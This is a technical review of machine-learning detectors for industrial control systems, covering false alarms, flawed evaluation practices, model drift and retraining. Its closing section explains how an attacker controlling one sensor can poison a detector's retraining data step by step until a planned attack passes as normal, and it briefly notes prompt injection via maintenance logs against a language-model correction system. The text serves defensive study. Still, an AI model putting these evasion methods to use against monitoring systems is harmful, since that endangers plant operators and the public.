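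Even with a very low error rate, a detector that blocks connections automatically can interrupt legitimate traffic many times a day. If it checks 50 connections every two seconds, it makes 2.16 million decisions a day. At one false alarm per 100,000 decisions, it would wrongly block a connection about 22 times a day. An attacker who can spoof traffic from a genuine controller could also cause the detector to block that controller.

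For this reason, many plants use the detector only to monitor traffic. A network switch sends it a copy of the traffic, and the detector cannot block the original, so communication continues even if the detector crashes. A passive detector is also easier to add to an existing plant. Wolsing and colleagues note that active security measures often require expensive changes to equipment, long downtime or new acceptance tests.

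The disadvantage is that a harmful command can open a breaker before anyone reads the alarm. A plant could follow NIST's advice to keep automatic blocking at the higher levels and also limit it to new connections from unknown devices, leaving established control connections alone. The detector studies described here all used recorded traffic, so they don't show how often this limited blocking would prevent damage or cause it.

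### Lists of permitted connections and commands

The main alternative to a learned detector is a list of what the plant permits. A connection list might contain each approved combination of server address, port number and client address, and any other connection raises an alarm. *Graph Convolutional Network-based Suspicious Communication Pair Estimation for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) explains that such lists suit control networks because they require no changes to devices and work even with protocols whose content the detector cannot read. But the lists often cause false alarms, for example when engineers build them from too short a recording of network traffic. The paper proposes a model that scores how suspicious an unlisted connection is, which would help operators decide which alarms to check first.

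A connection list cannot catch a harmful command sent over an approved connection, so engineers can also list the permitted function codes and the allowed range of each value. *A False Sense of Security?* (2022) helps show how much a learned classifier could add to these lists. It tested three classifiers on 274,628 packets from a miniature gas pipeline, each time leaving one category of attack out of the training data.

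The random forest still caught 100% of attacks with unusual function codes when that category was left out of training, and a neural network caught 99.9%, but a support vector machine caught only 54.1%. A list of permitted codes would catch these attacks without any training. For malicious commands that change settings such as set points, the random forest's recall fell from 97.8% to 2.2% when it had not trained on them. For commands that change the state of equipment, the neural network's recall fell from 90.3% to 6.3%. A list of permitted codes would not help much with these two categories, though limits on values would catch the more extreme settings.

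False pressure readings showed the same pattern. Without training on that attack, the classifiers could recognise absurd values, such as 6.9 × 10³¹, but did badly on false readings within the normal range. A simple limit on pressure would also catch the absurd values and miss the plausible ones. So without examples of an attack, these classifiers mostly caught what a short list of rules would have caught.

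Training on more attack examples improves detection, but few plants have enough of them. *Deployment Challenges of Industrial Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) used the same pipeline data and found that a random forest needed only about three examples to recognise an attack with an unused function code. Across all attacks, its recall was about 0.44 with 5,000 attack samples in training and 0.987 with 48,049.

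Detectors that learn only from normal traffic avoid this need and can check properties that a list of connections doesn't include. In 2021, Wolsing and colleagues used the same three recordings to compare the detector that checks average gaps with the one that checks message order.

| Attack recording | Average gap: precision, recall | Message order: precision, recall |
|---|---|---|
| Flood of messages in a power grid | 0.99, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
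| Altered, injected and replayed messages in a power grid | 0, 0 | 1.00, 0.95 |
| Modbus values altered between devices | 1.00, 0.98 | 0, 0 |

Altering Modbus values did not change the message order, so the order detector missed it completely. The gap detector failed on the second recording partly because the power-grid protocol repeats messages at varying intervals even in normal operation. Each detector alone would have missed one of the three attacks, but together they would have caught all three.

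Direct comparisons between learned detectors and rules have produced conflicting results. *On Specification-based Cyber-Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2022) describes a test on IEC 104, a protocol for controlling power grids, in which rules like Snort's were more accurate and the learned detector was more flexible. *Comparison of Approaches for Intrusion Detection in Substations* tested detection on the same protocol, using normal traffic and four attacks, and found some learned methods "rather encouraging". Rules performed badly, as did methods trained on unlabelled data.

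The rules in these two comparisons were signatures, which describe known attacks, so their success depends heavily on which attacks the test includes. A list of permitted traffic describes what is allowed, so it can catch a new attack that uses an unlisted connection or command. Neither comparison shows whether a learned detector would outperform a carefully maintained list. Until a test does, the list is the better starting point, because engineers can read it and test every entry before using it. A learned detector can then add checks on timing and message order and send its alarms to a person.

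## Why do models with high test scores do worse in a real plant?

High test scores often come from data that researchers selected or divided in ways that aren't possible in a working plant, and from recordings with far more attacks than are likely there. Few researchers seem to have compared a detector's test score with its later performance in a plant, so most of the evidence comes from re-examining the tests.

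These problems are common throughout security research. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) checked 30 papers from leading conferences for ten kinds of mistake. It found selection bias, which it calls sampling bias, at least partly present in 90% of the papers, and data snooping, which means training a model with information that wouldn't be available in practice, in 73%. Every paper had at least three of the ten mistakes. The papers cover subjects such as malware and website fingerprinting, not industrial control. But there is little reason to expect better in industry, where Wu and colleagues list scarce samples as a core problem.

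### One testbed and 36 attacks

*A Survey on Industrial Control System Testbeds and Datasets for Security Research* (2021) calls SWaT "probably the most used dataset" for intrusion detectors and notes that almost none of the papers using it specify the version. The data comes from one small plant with its own pumps, control logic and disturbances. *On the Generalizability and Transferability of Industrial Intrusion Detection Research* (Wolsing, 2026) notes that two industrial control systems are rarely identical, but reports few attempts to transfer detectors between industries.

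Researchers who work with the same recording for years learn which designs suit it. Their knowledge of the test data then shapes new detectors, even if every team keeps its training and test data separate. Arp and colleagues therefore recommend also testing on more recent data.

A laboratory recording can also make attacks too easy to find. Arp and colleagues retested Kitsune, a network detector built from autoencoders, on two hours of traffic from three PCs and nine connected devices during a malware infection. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, Kitsune caught 88.2% of the malicious packets. A simple rule that only counted packets in ten-second windows caught 99.6%. The infection caused an obvious jump in traffic, and normal activity seemed to stop when it began, so a high score on this recording is weak evidence that a detector would catch quieter attacks.

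With so few attacks, the scores are also imprecise. Suppose a detector catches 32 of SWaT's 36 attacks, or 89%. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 75% to 96% even if the 36 were a random sample of what the plant might face, and they aren't, because the testbed's staff designed them. Umer and colleagues used the recording to generate 117,960 attack patterns automatically, which gives far more material for testing. However, these patterns are other ways to reach the goals of the original attacks, such as overflowing a tank, so they may not cover an attacker with a different goal.

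### Normal running that differs between training and test

A process monitor that learns from normal data needs the plant's normal behaviour to stay roughly the same. *A Statistical Analysis Framework for ICS Process Datasets* (Turrin, Erba and colleagues, 2020) checked this for three common datasets. After removing the attack samples, it compared each sensor's readings in the training and test periods using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest difference between the two periods in the share of readings below the same value. If 30% of a tank's training readings are below 500 mm but 55% of its test readings are, the largest difference is at least 0.25. The paper counted a sensor as stable if this difference was under 0.20.

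They also compared the combinations of actuator positions in the two periods and then repeated the sensor test for each combination that occurred in both. The table gives their results for the first version of each recording.

| Recording | Stable sensors | Actuator combinations in the test that also occur in training | Stable sensors within the same combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| BATADAL (simulated) | 30 of 31 | 97% | 10 of 31 |
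| WADI | 69 of 84 | 83% | 18 of 84 |
| SWaT | 6 of 25 | 53% | 0 of 25 |

Only six of SWaT's 25 sensors behaved similarly in the training data and the normal part of the test data. Nearly half of the actuator combinations in the test data were new. Some of these may come from the attacks, since Turrin and colleagues don't mention removing attack samples from this count. The last column probably overstates the problem, because it counts a combination that lasted a few seconds the same as one that lasted for hours.

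Part of the difference comes from the attacks' after-effects. Turrin and colleagues observed that the testbed stays unstable for a long time after an attack, while the data is already labelled normal. If a detector keeps raising alarms during the recovery, those alarms count as false positives even though the response is reasonable. A process monitor can also lose recall for not raising an alarm during a labelled attack that had no effect on the process.

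Turrin and colleagues suggest removing sensors whose distributions differ between training and test, since these could cause false alarms. *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (2019) likewise advises using both datasets to select inputs when both are available. This improves the score, but it is data snooping by Arp and colleagues' definition. An engineer who installs a monitor in January can't know which sensors will behave differently in March. Comparing two earlier periods instead avoids the snooping, but it finds only the sensors that have already proved unstable. With either method, the monitor stops checking the removed sensors, so an attacker can forge their readings freely.

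### Start-ups, repairs and failures that never happened

Start-ups are often missing from the training data because people deliberately leave them out. MathWorks, which sells engineering software, tells users in its SWaT example to look for start-up periods to exclude from training. This makes sense for a model of steady operation, but the plant will start up again. If a plant restarts ten times a year and takes six hours each time, a monitor that treats start-up as abnormal could be in alarm for 60 hours a year.

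Engineers can train a separate model for start-ups or mark the monitor's output as invalid until the plant is steady. The second option leaves a gap in monitoring that an attacker could use. Repairs need similar treatment. Tests should report results for steady and unusual operation separately, because a few hours of unusual operation barely affect a yearly average.

Records for predictive maintenance have a less visible gap, because they leave out the failures that maintenance prevented. Suppose 40 bearings begin to vibrate strongly and would all fail within a month if left in place. The crew replaces 30 in time, and the other ten fail. The records now show 40 cases of strong vibration and ten failures, so a model trained on them learns that strong vibration leads to failure 25% of the time, when the true rate without replacement is 100%. The more bearings the crew replaces in time, the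 more the model underestimates the risk. If the plant then relies on the model and replaces fewer bearings early, more of them will fail.

A test on the same records won't reveal the mistake, because the test data have the same gap. Statisticians can treat each replaced bearing as censored, meaning that its life is known only to be at least as long as its time in service. But the usual methods for censored data don't fit here, because they assume that the replaced bearings were no closer to failure than the ones left in place, and the crew chose the worst ones. Inspecting the removed bearings and recording their wear gives the model better information.

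### Neighbouring seconds in training and test

Researchers often pool all the recorded seconds and assign each one at random to training or test. A stratified split does the same but keeps the share of attacks equal in both parts. If 70% of the seconds go to training, the chance that a test second has a direct neighbour in training is

1 − 0.3² = 0.91.

Almost every second in the test set is within five seconds of one in the training set. A tank's level barely changes in that time, so a model can score well by memorising readings without learning how the plant behaves. Overlapping windows make this worse. If a detector reads 30 seconds at a time and a new window starts every second, consecutive windows share 29 of their 30 readings.

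Random splits inflate test scores most for classifiers trained on labelled attacks, because they put seconds from the same attack in both the training and test data. Splitting by time doesn't fully solve this if the same type of attack occurs before and after the split. *A False Sense of Security?* attributes many detection rates above 99% to testing on the types of attack used in training, and its own test on gas-pipeline data showed that recall can fall sharply when a whole type is left out of training.

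Some researchers still use random splits. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) used one for 10 of the 11 detectors in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, a study of corrupted training data. They tested the eleventh in time order and cautioned that its results aren't directly comparable with the others.

Shuffling data within the training period is reasonable, for example to choose a threshold, provided that windows in different parts of the split don't overlap. The plant behaves differently from day to day, and a threshold set on one unusual day may be wrong for the rest. The final test data should still come from a later period, because a plant always uses its detector on days after those in the training data.

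### Scoring rules that reward random alarms

Many papers on anomaly detection use a scoring rule called point adjustment. If a detector raises an alarm at any moment during an attack, the rule counts every sample of that attack as detected. The reasoning, according to *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023), is that an operator can examine the data around one correct alarm and find the whole anomaly.

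The rule helps a detector that raises alarms at random. Suppose it does so on 1% of samples, and each attack lasts ten minutes, or 600 samples. The chance of at least one alarm during an attack is

1 − 0.99⁶⁰⁰ = 0.998.

When the data has SWaT's share of attack samples, point adjustment raises this detector's F1 from 0.02 to 0.96. The adjusted recall is 0.998 and the adjusted precision is 0.93.

Kim and colleagues found in 2022 that point adjustment gives random scores an almost perfect F1, according to Lyu's *Did We Actually Fix It?* (2026). *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) cites a report that random guessing can even beat leading models under this rule. A high F1 computed with point adjustment is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also gives the score of a random detector.

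Several changes reduce the inflation:

- Calculating precision before the adjustment, as *Navigating the Metric Maze* suggests, cuts the random detector's F1 from 0.96 to 0.22. That is the same as for a detector that is always in alarm.
- Counting an attack as detected only if an alarm comes within its first *k* samples rewards early detection. With *k* = 60, the random detector catches 45% of attacks.
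- Requiring alarms on at least *K*% of an attack's samples before adjusting (PA%K) leaves the random detector with almost nothing if *K* is 20.

Another approach subtracts what luck would earn. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) adopts a correction long used in other parts of statistics:

adjusted score = (*V* − *E*) / (*V*ₘₐₓ − *E*),

where *V* is the detector's score, *E* is the expected score of a random detector and *V*ₘₐₓ is the highest possible score. If a random detector earns 0.96, a detector with an F1 of 0.98 has an adjusted score of only 0.5, and one with 0.93 does worse than chance.

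Lyu tested whether a random detector could score well on the newer measures, using six datasets that don't include SWaT. A single random run mostly did not. The weakest measure was affiliation-F1, which gives credit for alarms close to an anomaly. The random detector reached 90% of the best real detector's affiliation-F1 score on at most 11% of the series.

The result changed when Lyu kept the best of several random runs. With the best of three, affiliation-F1 passed 25%, Lyu's threshold for calling a measure "gameable". Measures based on the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate, passed it with the best of nine to 11. Measures based on precision and recall, along with PA%K, hardly changed, except on one collection after many runs. Researchers who try many settings and report the best one benefit from the same effect, so they should say how many they tried. Lyu's paper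 is a single-author preprint, but its main recommendation, to prefer precision and recall, agrees with Arp and colleagues' advice for rare attacks.

### Five thousand false alarms for one hour of attack

Even a fair score on a recording can mislead if attacks are much rarer in the plant than in the recording. *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026) gives the share of attack samples in SWaT, WADI and HAI. HAI was recorded on a testbed that combines boiler, turbine and water-treatment equipment with simulated power generation. The table applies the precision formula from the start of this report to a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate.

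| Data | Share of attack samples | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 12.14% | 93% |
| WADI | 5.78% | 85% |
| HAI | 4.00% | 79% |
| A plant with one hour of attack a year | 0.011% | 1% |

Suppose the plant's detector checks the process once a minute. A year has 525,600 minutes, and the attack lasts 60 of them. The detector raises an alarm during 0.9 × 60 = 54 of those. It also raises a false alarm in 1% of the 525,540 normal minutes, or about 5,255. Only 54 of the 5,309 alarms are correct, and the operators get about 14 false alarms a day.

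Grouping consecutive alarms into events reduces this workload, but it also changes the precision. If false alarms typically last ten minutes, because a sticking valve or a pump test keeps the readings unusual, then 5,255 false minutes become about 526 events, or ten a week. The attack also becomes a single event, so precision counted by event is 1 in 527, or 0.2%, even though operators have only a tenth as many alarms to check. If the false alarms are mostly isolated minutes, grouping hardly reduces their number.

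Recordings with long attacks can have the opposite problem. *TimeSeriesBench* (2024) gives an example in which a detector finds one long anomaly and raises two false alarms. Its precision is up to 0.8 when counted by sample with point adjustment, but about 0.33 when counted by event. The event count is closer to operators' experience because they respond to events.

Grouping affects recall too, as the ten-hour attack segment in SWaT showed. If a detector with 90% recall by minute catches nine out of ten attacks completely and misses the tenth, a plant with one attack a year has a 10% chance of getting no warning of it.

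### A test that resembles the plant

In a sound test, engineers train the detector and set its threshold on an earlier period of data, then keep both unchanged when they test on a later period. The gap between the periods should be longer than the detector's window and long enough for the process to settle, which took nearly two hours after one of the SWaT attacks. The later period should include start-ups, repairs and different weather. *Comparison of industrial control system anomaly detection methods* (Sobonski and Roedig, 2024) found that changing environmental conditions were a significant challenge for detectors on a simulated autoclave. Simple methods did very well in the same study, so the test should include one for comparison, along with a random detector.

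Scoring should credit each detected attack once, and only if the alarm comes early enough for an operator to act. If a tank overflows 400 seconds after an attack begins and an operator needs 120 seconds to stop the inflow, the alarm must come within the first 280 seconds. False alarms should be reported as events per day or week. If each false event lasts ten minutes, a limit of one a week at the plant above would require a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, a tenth of the detector's rate.

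Showing that a detector meets such a limit takes longer than most recordings last. The attack part of SWaT contains 395,298 normal seconds, or about 4.6 days. If false events occur independently at a constant rate, a detector with no false events in *T* days could still, at 95% confidence, have a rate as high as

3 / *T* per day.

For SWaT, that is up to 4.6 false events a week. Supporting a claim of less than one a week requires three weeks without any false events, and the claim then applies only to conditions like those of the three weeks. Such a test can't establish how long the claim stays valid after the plant changes.

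Engineers should also test the detector at a site they didn't use to design it. They can retrain it on the new site's normal data without changing its settings, which shows whether the method works elsewhere. They can also use the trained model without retraining it, but this is much harder because the sites have different sensors. The SWaT dataset has 51 columns, for example, and WADI has 123. Most plants would retrain, so the first test is usually more relevant to them.

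*Ti-iLSTM* (2026) attempts the harder test of training a small model on a stratified split of SWaT and applying it to WADI without retraining. But it lists 162,824 WADI samples as attacks and 109,092 as normal, although attacks make up 5.78% of the 172,800 samples in WADI's attack recording. That recording has about 162,816 normal samples, so the paper may have swapped the two labels. WADI is also a weak choice for an unseen site because it can receive treated water from SWaT. HAI would be more independent.

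Engineers can measure false alarms most realistically by connecting the detector passively to the plant where it will run and recording its alarms for several weeks. This requires no attacks. Recall still has to be measured with attacks staged on a testbed or simulator, so engineers should report the two results separately. Combining them into one F1 score would mix the plant's false alarms with the testbed's share of attacks.

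## What happens to a model when the plant changes?

Wear, repairs, weather and new materials change a plant, but a trained model keeps applying the rule it learned from older data. Depending on the model and the change, it can raise a stream of false alarms, miss faults and attacks, or produce wrong estimates that no one notices.

### Changed inputs and changed relations

Engineers train many models on pairs of an input *x* and its right answer *y*. The probability of a pair splits into two factors, and either can change:

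*P*(*x*, *y*) = *P*(*x*) *P*(*y* | *x*).

*P*(*x*) describes how often each input occurs, and *P*(*y* | *x*) describes which answer goes with it. Suppose a soft sensor estimates purity from temperature and pressure. Running the process a little hotter changes *P*(*x*), but the estimate stays accurate if the training data covered the higher temperature. With a new feedstock, the same temperature and pressure may go with a lower purity. That changes *P*(*y* | *x*), so the model is wrong even on inputs similar to its training data.

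Many papers call a change in the inputs "data drift" or "covariate drift" and use "concept drift" only for a change in the relation between inputs and output. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) describes concept drift in this sense as harder to observe and more damaging, because the inputs can look the same as before. In a plant, one event often causes both kinds of drift.

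| Change in the plant | Effect on the inputs | Effect on the relation |
|---|---|---|
| Season | Water and air temperatures shift | Often none, unless something unmeasured changes too |
| Sensor recalibration | Readings jump by a fixed amount or proportion | The same reading stands for a different true value |
| Fouling (deposits in pipes and heat exchangers) | Flows and temperatures creep | The same steam flow heats the product less |
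| New feedstock | Sometimes hardly any | The same temperature and pressure go with a different purity |
| Replaced pump | Flow readings rise | The tank level falls faster when the pump runs |
| Revised control logic | New combinations of level and pump state appear | Physical relations stay the same, but learned rules about when the pump starts are wrong |

A check based on a physical invariant still works when the control logic changes, but a learned monitor may not. If it was trained only on data in which the pump starts at 800 mm, it may raise an alarm when the new logic starts the pump at 700 mm.

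Seasonal changes can also expose selection bias if the training data didn't cover them. Bøhn, Eidnes and Jonassen (2024), in *Machine learning in wastewater treatment*, modelled a pilot reactor that removes nitrogen from wastewater. Nonlinear models fitted the training and validation data best, but linear models did better in a later test period, when the temperature had shifted with the season.

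### False alarms in one model, silent misses in another

A process monitor compares new readings with the normal readings it was trained on, so drift often shows up as false alarms. A soft sensor's error stays hidden until the next laboratory result, because there is nothing to check its estimate against before then. A fault classifier can also fail silently. Suppose it reports a worn bearing when vibration exceeds 7 mm/s, and a technician fits a new sensor that reads 20% too low. A bearing vibrating at 8 mm/s now reads as 6.4 mm/s, and the classifier gives no warning.

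Drift can make even a single monitor raise more false alarms or miss more attacks. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm when a residual is more than three standard deviations above its usual average. If the residuals are normally distributed, this happens on 0.13% of normal samples, and the monitor catches 84% of samples from an attack that adds four standard deviations to the residual. If drift moves the average up by one standard deviation, false alarms rise to 2.3% of normal samples. If drift moves it down by one, false alarms almost disappear, but the monitor catches only 50% of the attack samples. Operators would soon report the extra alarms, but few would report a drop in alarms.

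### Decline measured on industrial data

*Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing* (Gao, Perathoner and colleagues, 2026) uses five years of Merck's production records, covering about 1,200 batches of a chemical product. A random forest predicted one quality measure from raw-material tests and environmental data. During the five years, a supplier moved production to another site, which affected about 30% of the batches.

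The team measured errors against the width of the control range, the band in which the quality measure should stay. Without retraining, errors kept exceeding this width, and many were more than twice as large. This happened both after the supplier's move and under gradual drift. Retraining every 100 batches (about every seven months) helped only slightly. Retraining every five batches (about every ten days) reduced out-of-range predictions by roughly 80%.

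The same paper's summary of its benchmark shows a smaller benefit. Retraining every five batches reduced the worst errors by 25–30% after the sudden change and by 10–15% under gradual drift. The paper doesn't reconcile these figures with the 80%. Some error also remained however often the team retrained. They thought the most likely reason was that the inputs were missing something that affects quality, which retraining cannot correct.

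The clearest measurements for process monitors compare data from different years. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* describes a monitor trained on SWaT's 2015 data, with a threshold that should give about one false alarm every three hours. On normal data from 2017, it gave three or four an hour, mostly from the same few sensors. Resetting the threshold with 2017 data brought false alarms back down on 2019 data, as did retraining the model, but neither version detected the 2019 attacks well.

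The paper treats the failed recalibration as indirect evidence that relations in the testbed had changed, as well as the readings. The attack data are limited, however, because each 2019 recording lasts about four hours. A version of the detector that monitors network traffic caught two of six attacks in 2019, compared with 22 of 41 in 2015. Even if its detection rate had not changed since 2015, it would catch two or fewer of six attacks more than a quarter of the time by chance.

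Gu, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control*, report how often models in use need retraining. Their company, Liveline Technologies, has run learned controllers in car-parts plants since 2023. Each product's models went through an average of 3.2 retraining cycles a quarter, about one every four weeks. Equipment or process changes triggered 68% of the cycles, and falling performance triggered the other 32%. These figures come from the supplier, have not been independently audited, and cover only polymer processing.

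### A cumulative-sum test for drift

*Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) divides tests that follow a model's performance into three families: statistical process control, comparisons between time windows, and ensembles of models. The cumulative sum, which some process monitors also use to detect attacks, is a standard tool of statistical process control. For a residual *r*ₜ, the test computes

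*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *r*ₜ − *k*)

and raises an alarm when *S*ₜ reaches *h*. The allowance *k* keeps small random residuals from accumulating.

Suppose drift raises the average residual from 0 to 0.5, with *k* = 0.25 and *h* = 5. The sum then grows by 0.25 per sample on average and reaches 5 after about 20 samples. A smaller *k* gives a faster alarm but more false ones. If normal residuals are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the average number of samples between false alarms is approximately

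*N* ≈ (exp(2*ac*) − 2*ac* − 1) / (2*a*²), where *a* = *k*/σ and *c* = *h*/σ + 1.166.

When *k* = 0, this becomes *c*². The table uses σ = 0.5, *h* = 5 and one sample a minute.

| *k* | Samples to detect an average residual of 0.5 | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20 | 98 days |
| 0.15 | 14 | 3 days |
| 0.10 | 13 | 17 hours |
| 0 | 10 | 2 hours |

Cutting *k* from 0.25 to 0.10 saves about seven minutes but raises false alarms from about four a year to ten a week. Real residuals are often correlated, for example while a valve sticks, which would make false alarms even more frequent.

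A smaller *k* helps detect slower drift, but *h* must also rise to keep false alarms rare. With *k* = 0.10 and *h* = 11, false alarms are about as rare as in the table's top row. The test then takes 28 samples to detect an average residual of 0.5 and about 100 to detect one of 0.2, which took about 300 with the original settings.

*Real-time optimization with online learning for pressure swing adsorption* (2026) applies a closely related test to a gas-separation process. The test adds up how far a plant indicator has moved in the unfavourable direction since the last optimisation, and starts retraining when the sum reaches a threshold. If retraining started only after the process broke a limit, the process would stay outside its specification while engineers gathered new data.

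The test needs measured values to compare with the model's predictions, and how soon they arrive depends on the model. A process monitor that predicts the next reading has one at every step. A soft sensor checked against one laboratory sample a day needs 20 days to collect 20 residuals. Engineers can instead compare recent inputs with the training data, as Gu and colleagues do with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and a similar index. This comparison gives a result sooner, but it misses a change in the relation between inputs and output if the inputs look the same.

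### Five responses and what each requires

| Response | What happens | Validation and change control |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the model frozen | The approved model stays in use and its errors may grow | One approval, then regular checks against independent measurements |
| Retrain on a schedule | Engineers rebuild the model from recent data at fixed intervals | A full test before each release, in a planned maintenance window |
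| Retrain on an alarm | Engineers rebuild the model after a drift test responds | The same test at short notice, and an explanation of the alarm |
| Update continuously | The model changes with each new right answer | Limits on updates approved in advance, a frozen copy for comparison and a way to restore it |
| Return to a conventional method | A PID controller, fixed alarm limits or manual sampling takes over | Regular tests of the conventional method, and approval before the model returns |

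Plants have a good reason to freeze models. In *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation*, Zong, Jia and colleagues (2026) write that changing a validated model's parameters invalidates its certification and may make it perform worse in conditions where it worked before. They leave the soft sensor unchanged and add a bounded correction to its output. A language model infers from maintenance records and shift logs what has changed, such as a sensor's zero point or the feed, and the system combines this inference with measurements. When the evidence is weak, the system reverts to the soft sensor's original output.

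In tests on a mineral-thickening process and a penicillin dataset, this cut the average error by more than 20% in the larger shifts. But the correction changes the input to any controller that uses it, so it needs its own validation. Attackers could also use the logs for prompt injection.

Researchers disagree about whether to retrain on a schedule or in response to an alarm. Gao and colleagues prefer a schedule because an alarm comes only after the model has made bad predictions, and because unexpected updates could disrupt production. They did not test retraining in response to an alarm. *Drift-Aware Online Dynamic Learning for Nonstationary Multivariate Time Series* (2026) provides some evidence for using alarms. In its work on sintering, which fuses iron ore into lumps for blast furnaces, responding to detected drift contributed more than steady small updates. However, the full method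 predicted total iron content less accurately than a constant average would have.

*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared retraining on a schedule with retraining after an alarm in 3,933 simulated runs. After abrupt or gradual drift in synthetic data, models that stayed fixed between retrainings were roughly 9 to 16 percentage points more accurate when retrained on a schedule than when retrained after either kind of alarm. Alarms did better only when the data alternated between two states.

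That result is partly due to the settings. One policy retrained when the error rate over 200 predictions passed 27%, although the normal rate was 23.8%. If errors are independent, the rate would pass 27% by chance about one time in seven, so this policy was bound to waste much of its limited budget before any drift began. None of the data came from a plant, because Dasari rejected wind-farm and pump records as unsuitable for the comparison.

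In the same study, models that updated after every sample gained almost nothing from further retraining. But these were simple linear models that received each correct answer immediately, and few soft sensors could get answers that quickly. Continuous updating also leaves no time to test each version before use.

*When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) treats the decision as a trade-off between the cost of retraining and the cost of mistakes. Suppose retraining and validation cost *R*, and each week since the last retraining adds *m* to the weekly loss from errors. The cheapest retraining interval is √(2*R*/*m*) weeks. With *R* = $8,000 and *m* = $250, that is eight weeks. If more thorough validation quadruples *R*, the interval doubles to 16 weeks.

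A retrained model may not be better than the one it replaces. In Gu and colleagues' system, 22% of retrained models failed a test on production data held back from training. The system installs a model only if it beats the current one and meets fixed minimum scores. A retrained process monitor also needs a test with staged attacks, because retraining restored the SWaT monitor's low false-alarm rate but the monitor did not detect attacks well.

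After a sudden change, there may be too little new data to retrain on. Gao and colleagues found that their model needed data from about 100 batches, or around seven months of production. Five batches after a supplier's move, 95 of the latest 100 still reflect the old material. A conventional method can fill in until there is enough new data, and Gu and colleagues keep a PID controller running in parallel for this purpose.

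### Ageing equipment or a patient attacker

A drift alarm shows that the residuals have shifted, but the same shift can have different causes. Suppose a tank's reported level moves away from the predicted level by 1 mm a day. A failing sensor or an attacker who adds 1 mm to the reading each day could cause this. The residuals, and therefore *S*ₜ, are identical in both cases, so no choice of *k* or *h* can separate them. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (2025) calls this ambiguity inherent wherever drift and anomalies occur together.

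Retraining automatically after a drift alarm can help an attacker. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* describes how an attacker can shift the readings slowly so that the retrained detector accepts a later attack as normal. Restarting the drift test from a new reference after each retraining also hides the total change. If each restart absorbs a shift of 1%, twenty restarts absorb about 20%. Engineers can detect the total change by also comparing current values with those recorded when the model was first approved, but this comparison doesn't identify the cause.

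To find the cause, someone has to check the equipment or use a measurement that the attacker is unlikely to control. They can read a gauge on the tank, test the sensor against a known level or send a sample to the laboratory. Maintenance records can help explain sudden changes, such as a jump on the day a crew replaced a pump, although an attacker could act on the same day. Fouling and wear leave no such record, so retraining after a slow drift should wait until someone has physically checked the cause.

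## How does corrupted data get into a plant's models, and what damage does it do?

Corrupted data can come from a plant's own archive, the readings it collects for retraining, or shared data and ready-made models from outside. The damage depends heavily on the type of model. In one test on SWaT data, the same small amount of mislabelled attack data more than halved one detector's F1 score but hardly affected another's.

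### Five routes to a corrupted model

An intruder with access to the historian can change stored values while the plant keeps running normally, so operators have no reason to suspect anything. The change takes effect only when engineers next train a model. A fault in the software that exports or rescales the data can have the same effect.

Genuine records can also carry the wrong label. Ozbek and colleagues write that missing labels, misaligned event times and careless merging of exports can put attack data in an archive of normal data. For example, if the incident log's clock is an hour ahead of the historian's, the label for a 20-minute attack falls on normal readings an hour later, and the readings from the attack count as normal.

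An attacker who controls a sensor can send false readings while the plant is collecting data for retraining, and the historian stores them as received.

The other two routes start outside the plant. If several sites train a model together, one may contribute bad data. A supplier may also deliver a pretrained model containing a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes the output when a particular pattern, called the trigger, appears in the input.

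### How small steps add up

A plant can refuse to retrain on any data that raised an alarm, and *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* assumes that it does. This rule keeps out a large, sudden forgery but not a series of small ones, because each retraining on a small forgery changes what raises an alarm next time.

Suppose a monitor accepts tank levels up to 2% above the highest level in its training data, and an attacker uses the whole allowance before each retraining. After *n* rounds, the limit is 1.02ⁿ times its original value. Ten rounds raise it by about 22% (1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1.219). A limit of 800 mm would rise to about 975 mm, with no single increase larger than 20 mm.

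A model that learns an average moves more slowly because old data dilute the new. If new readings make up a tenth of the training data and are all 2% too high, the average rises by only 0.2% per round, or about 2% in ten rounds. A long training history slows an attacker, but it also slows the model's response to real changes in the plant.

### Poisoning through a single sensor

*Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2021) was, by its own account, the first study to poison neural-network detectors in industrial control through retraining. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) extended the work to more datasets and a simulated chemical plant. Both assume an attacker who controls one sensor and knows the detector completely. The PLC and the detector receive the same false readings.

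The attacker wants the retrained detector to accept a planned attack *A*. If *D* is the honest training data, *P* the false readings and *w* the parameters that result from training on both, the attacker looks for the *P* that

minimises error(*A*; *w*), subject to residual(*P*) ≤ θ and residual(*N*) ≤ θ,

where *N* is normal data that the detector has not trained on and θ is the alarm threshold. The condition on *P* keeps the false readings from raising an alarm before retraining. The condition on *N* matters because a detector that started raising alarms in normal running would attract attention.

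Kravchik and colleagues compared two ways of choosing false readings to poison a detector's training data. One moves the readings step by step from normal values towards those of the planned attack. The other calculates how each false reading would change the trained model. They tested both on seven SWaT attacks that falsify a tank level, with detectors that examined between two and 30 readings at a time. The step-by-step method succeeded in 25 of 28 cases and the other in 20. Successful poisoning took between one and 39 altered sequences.

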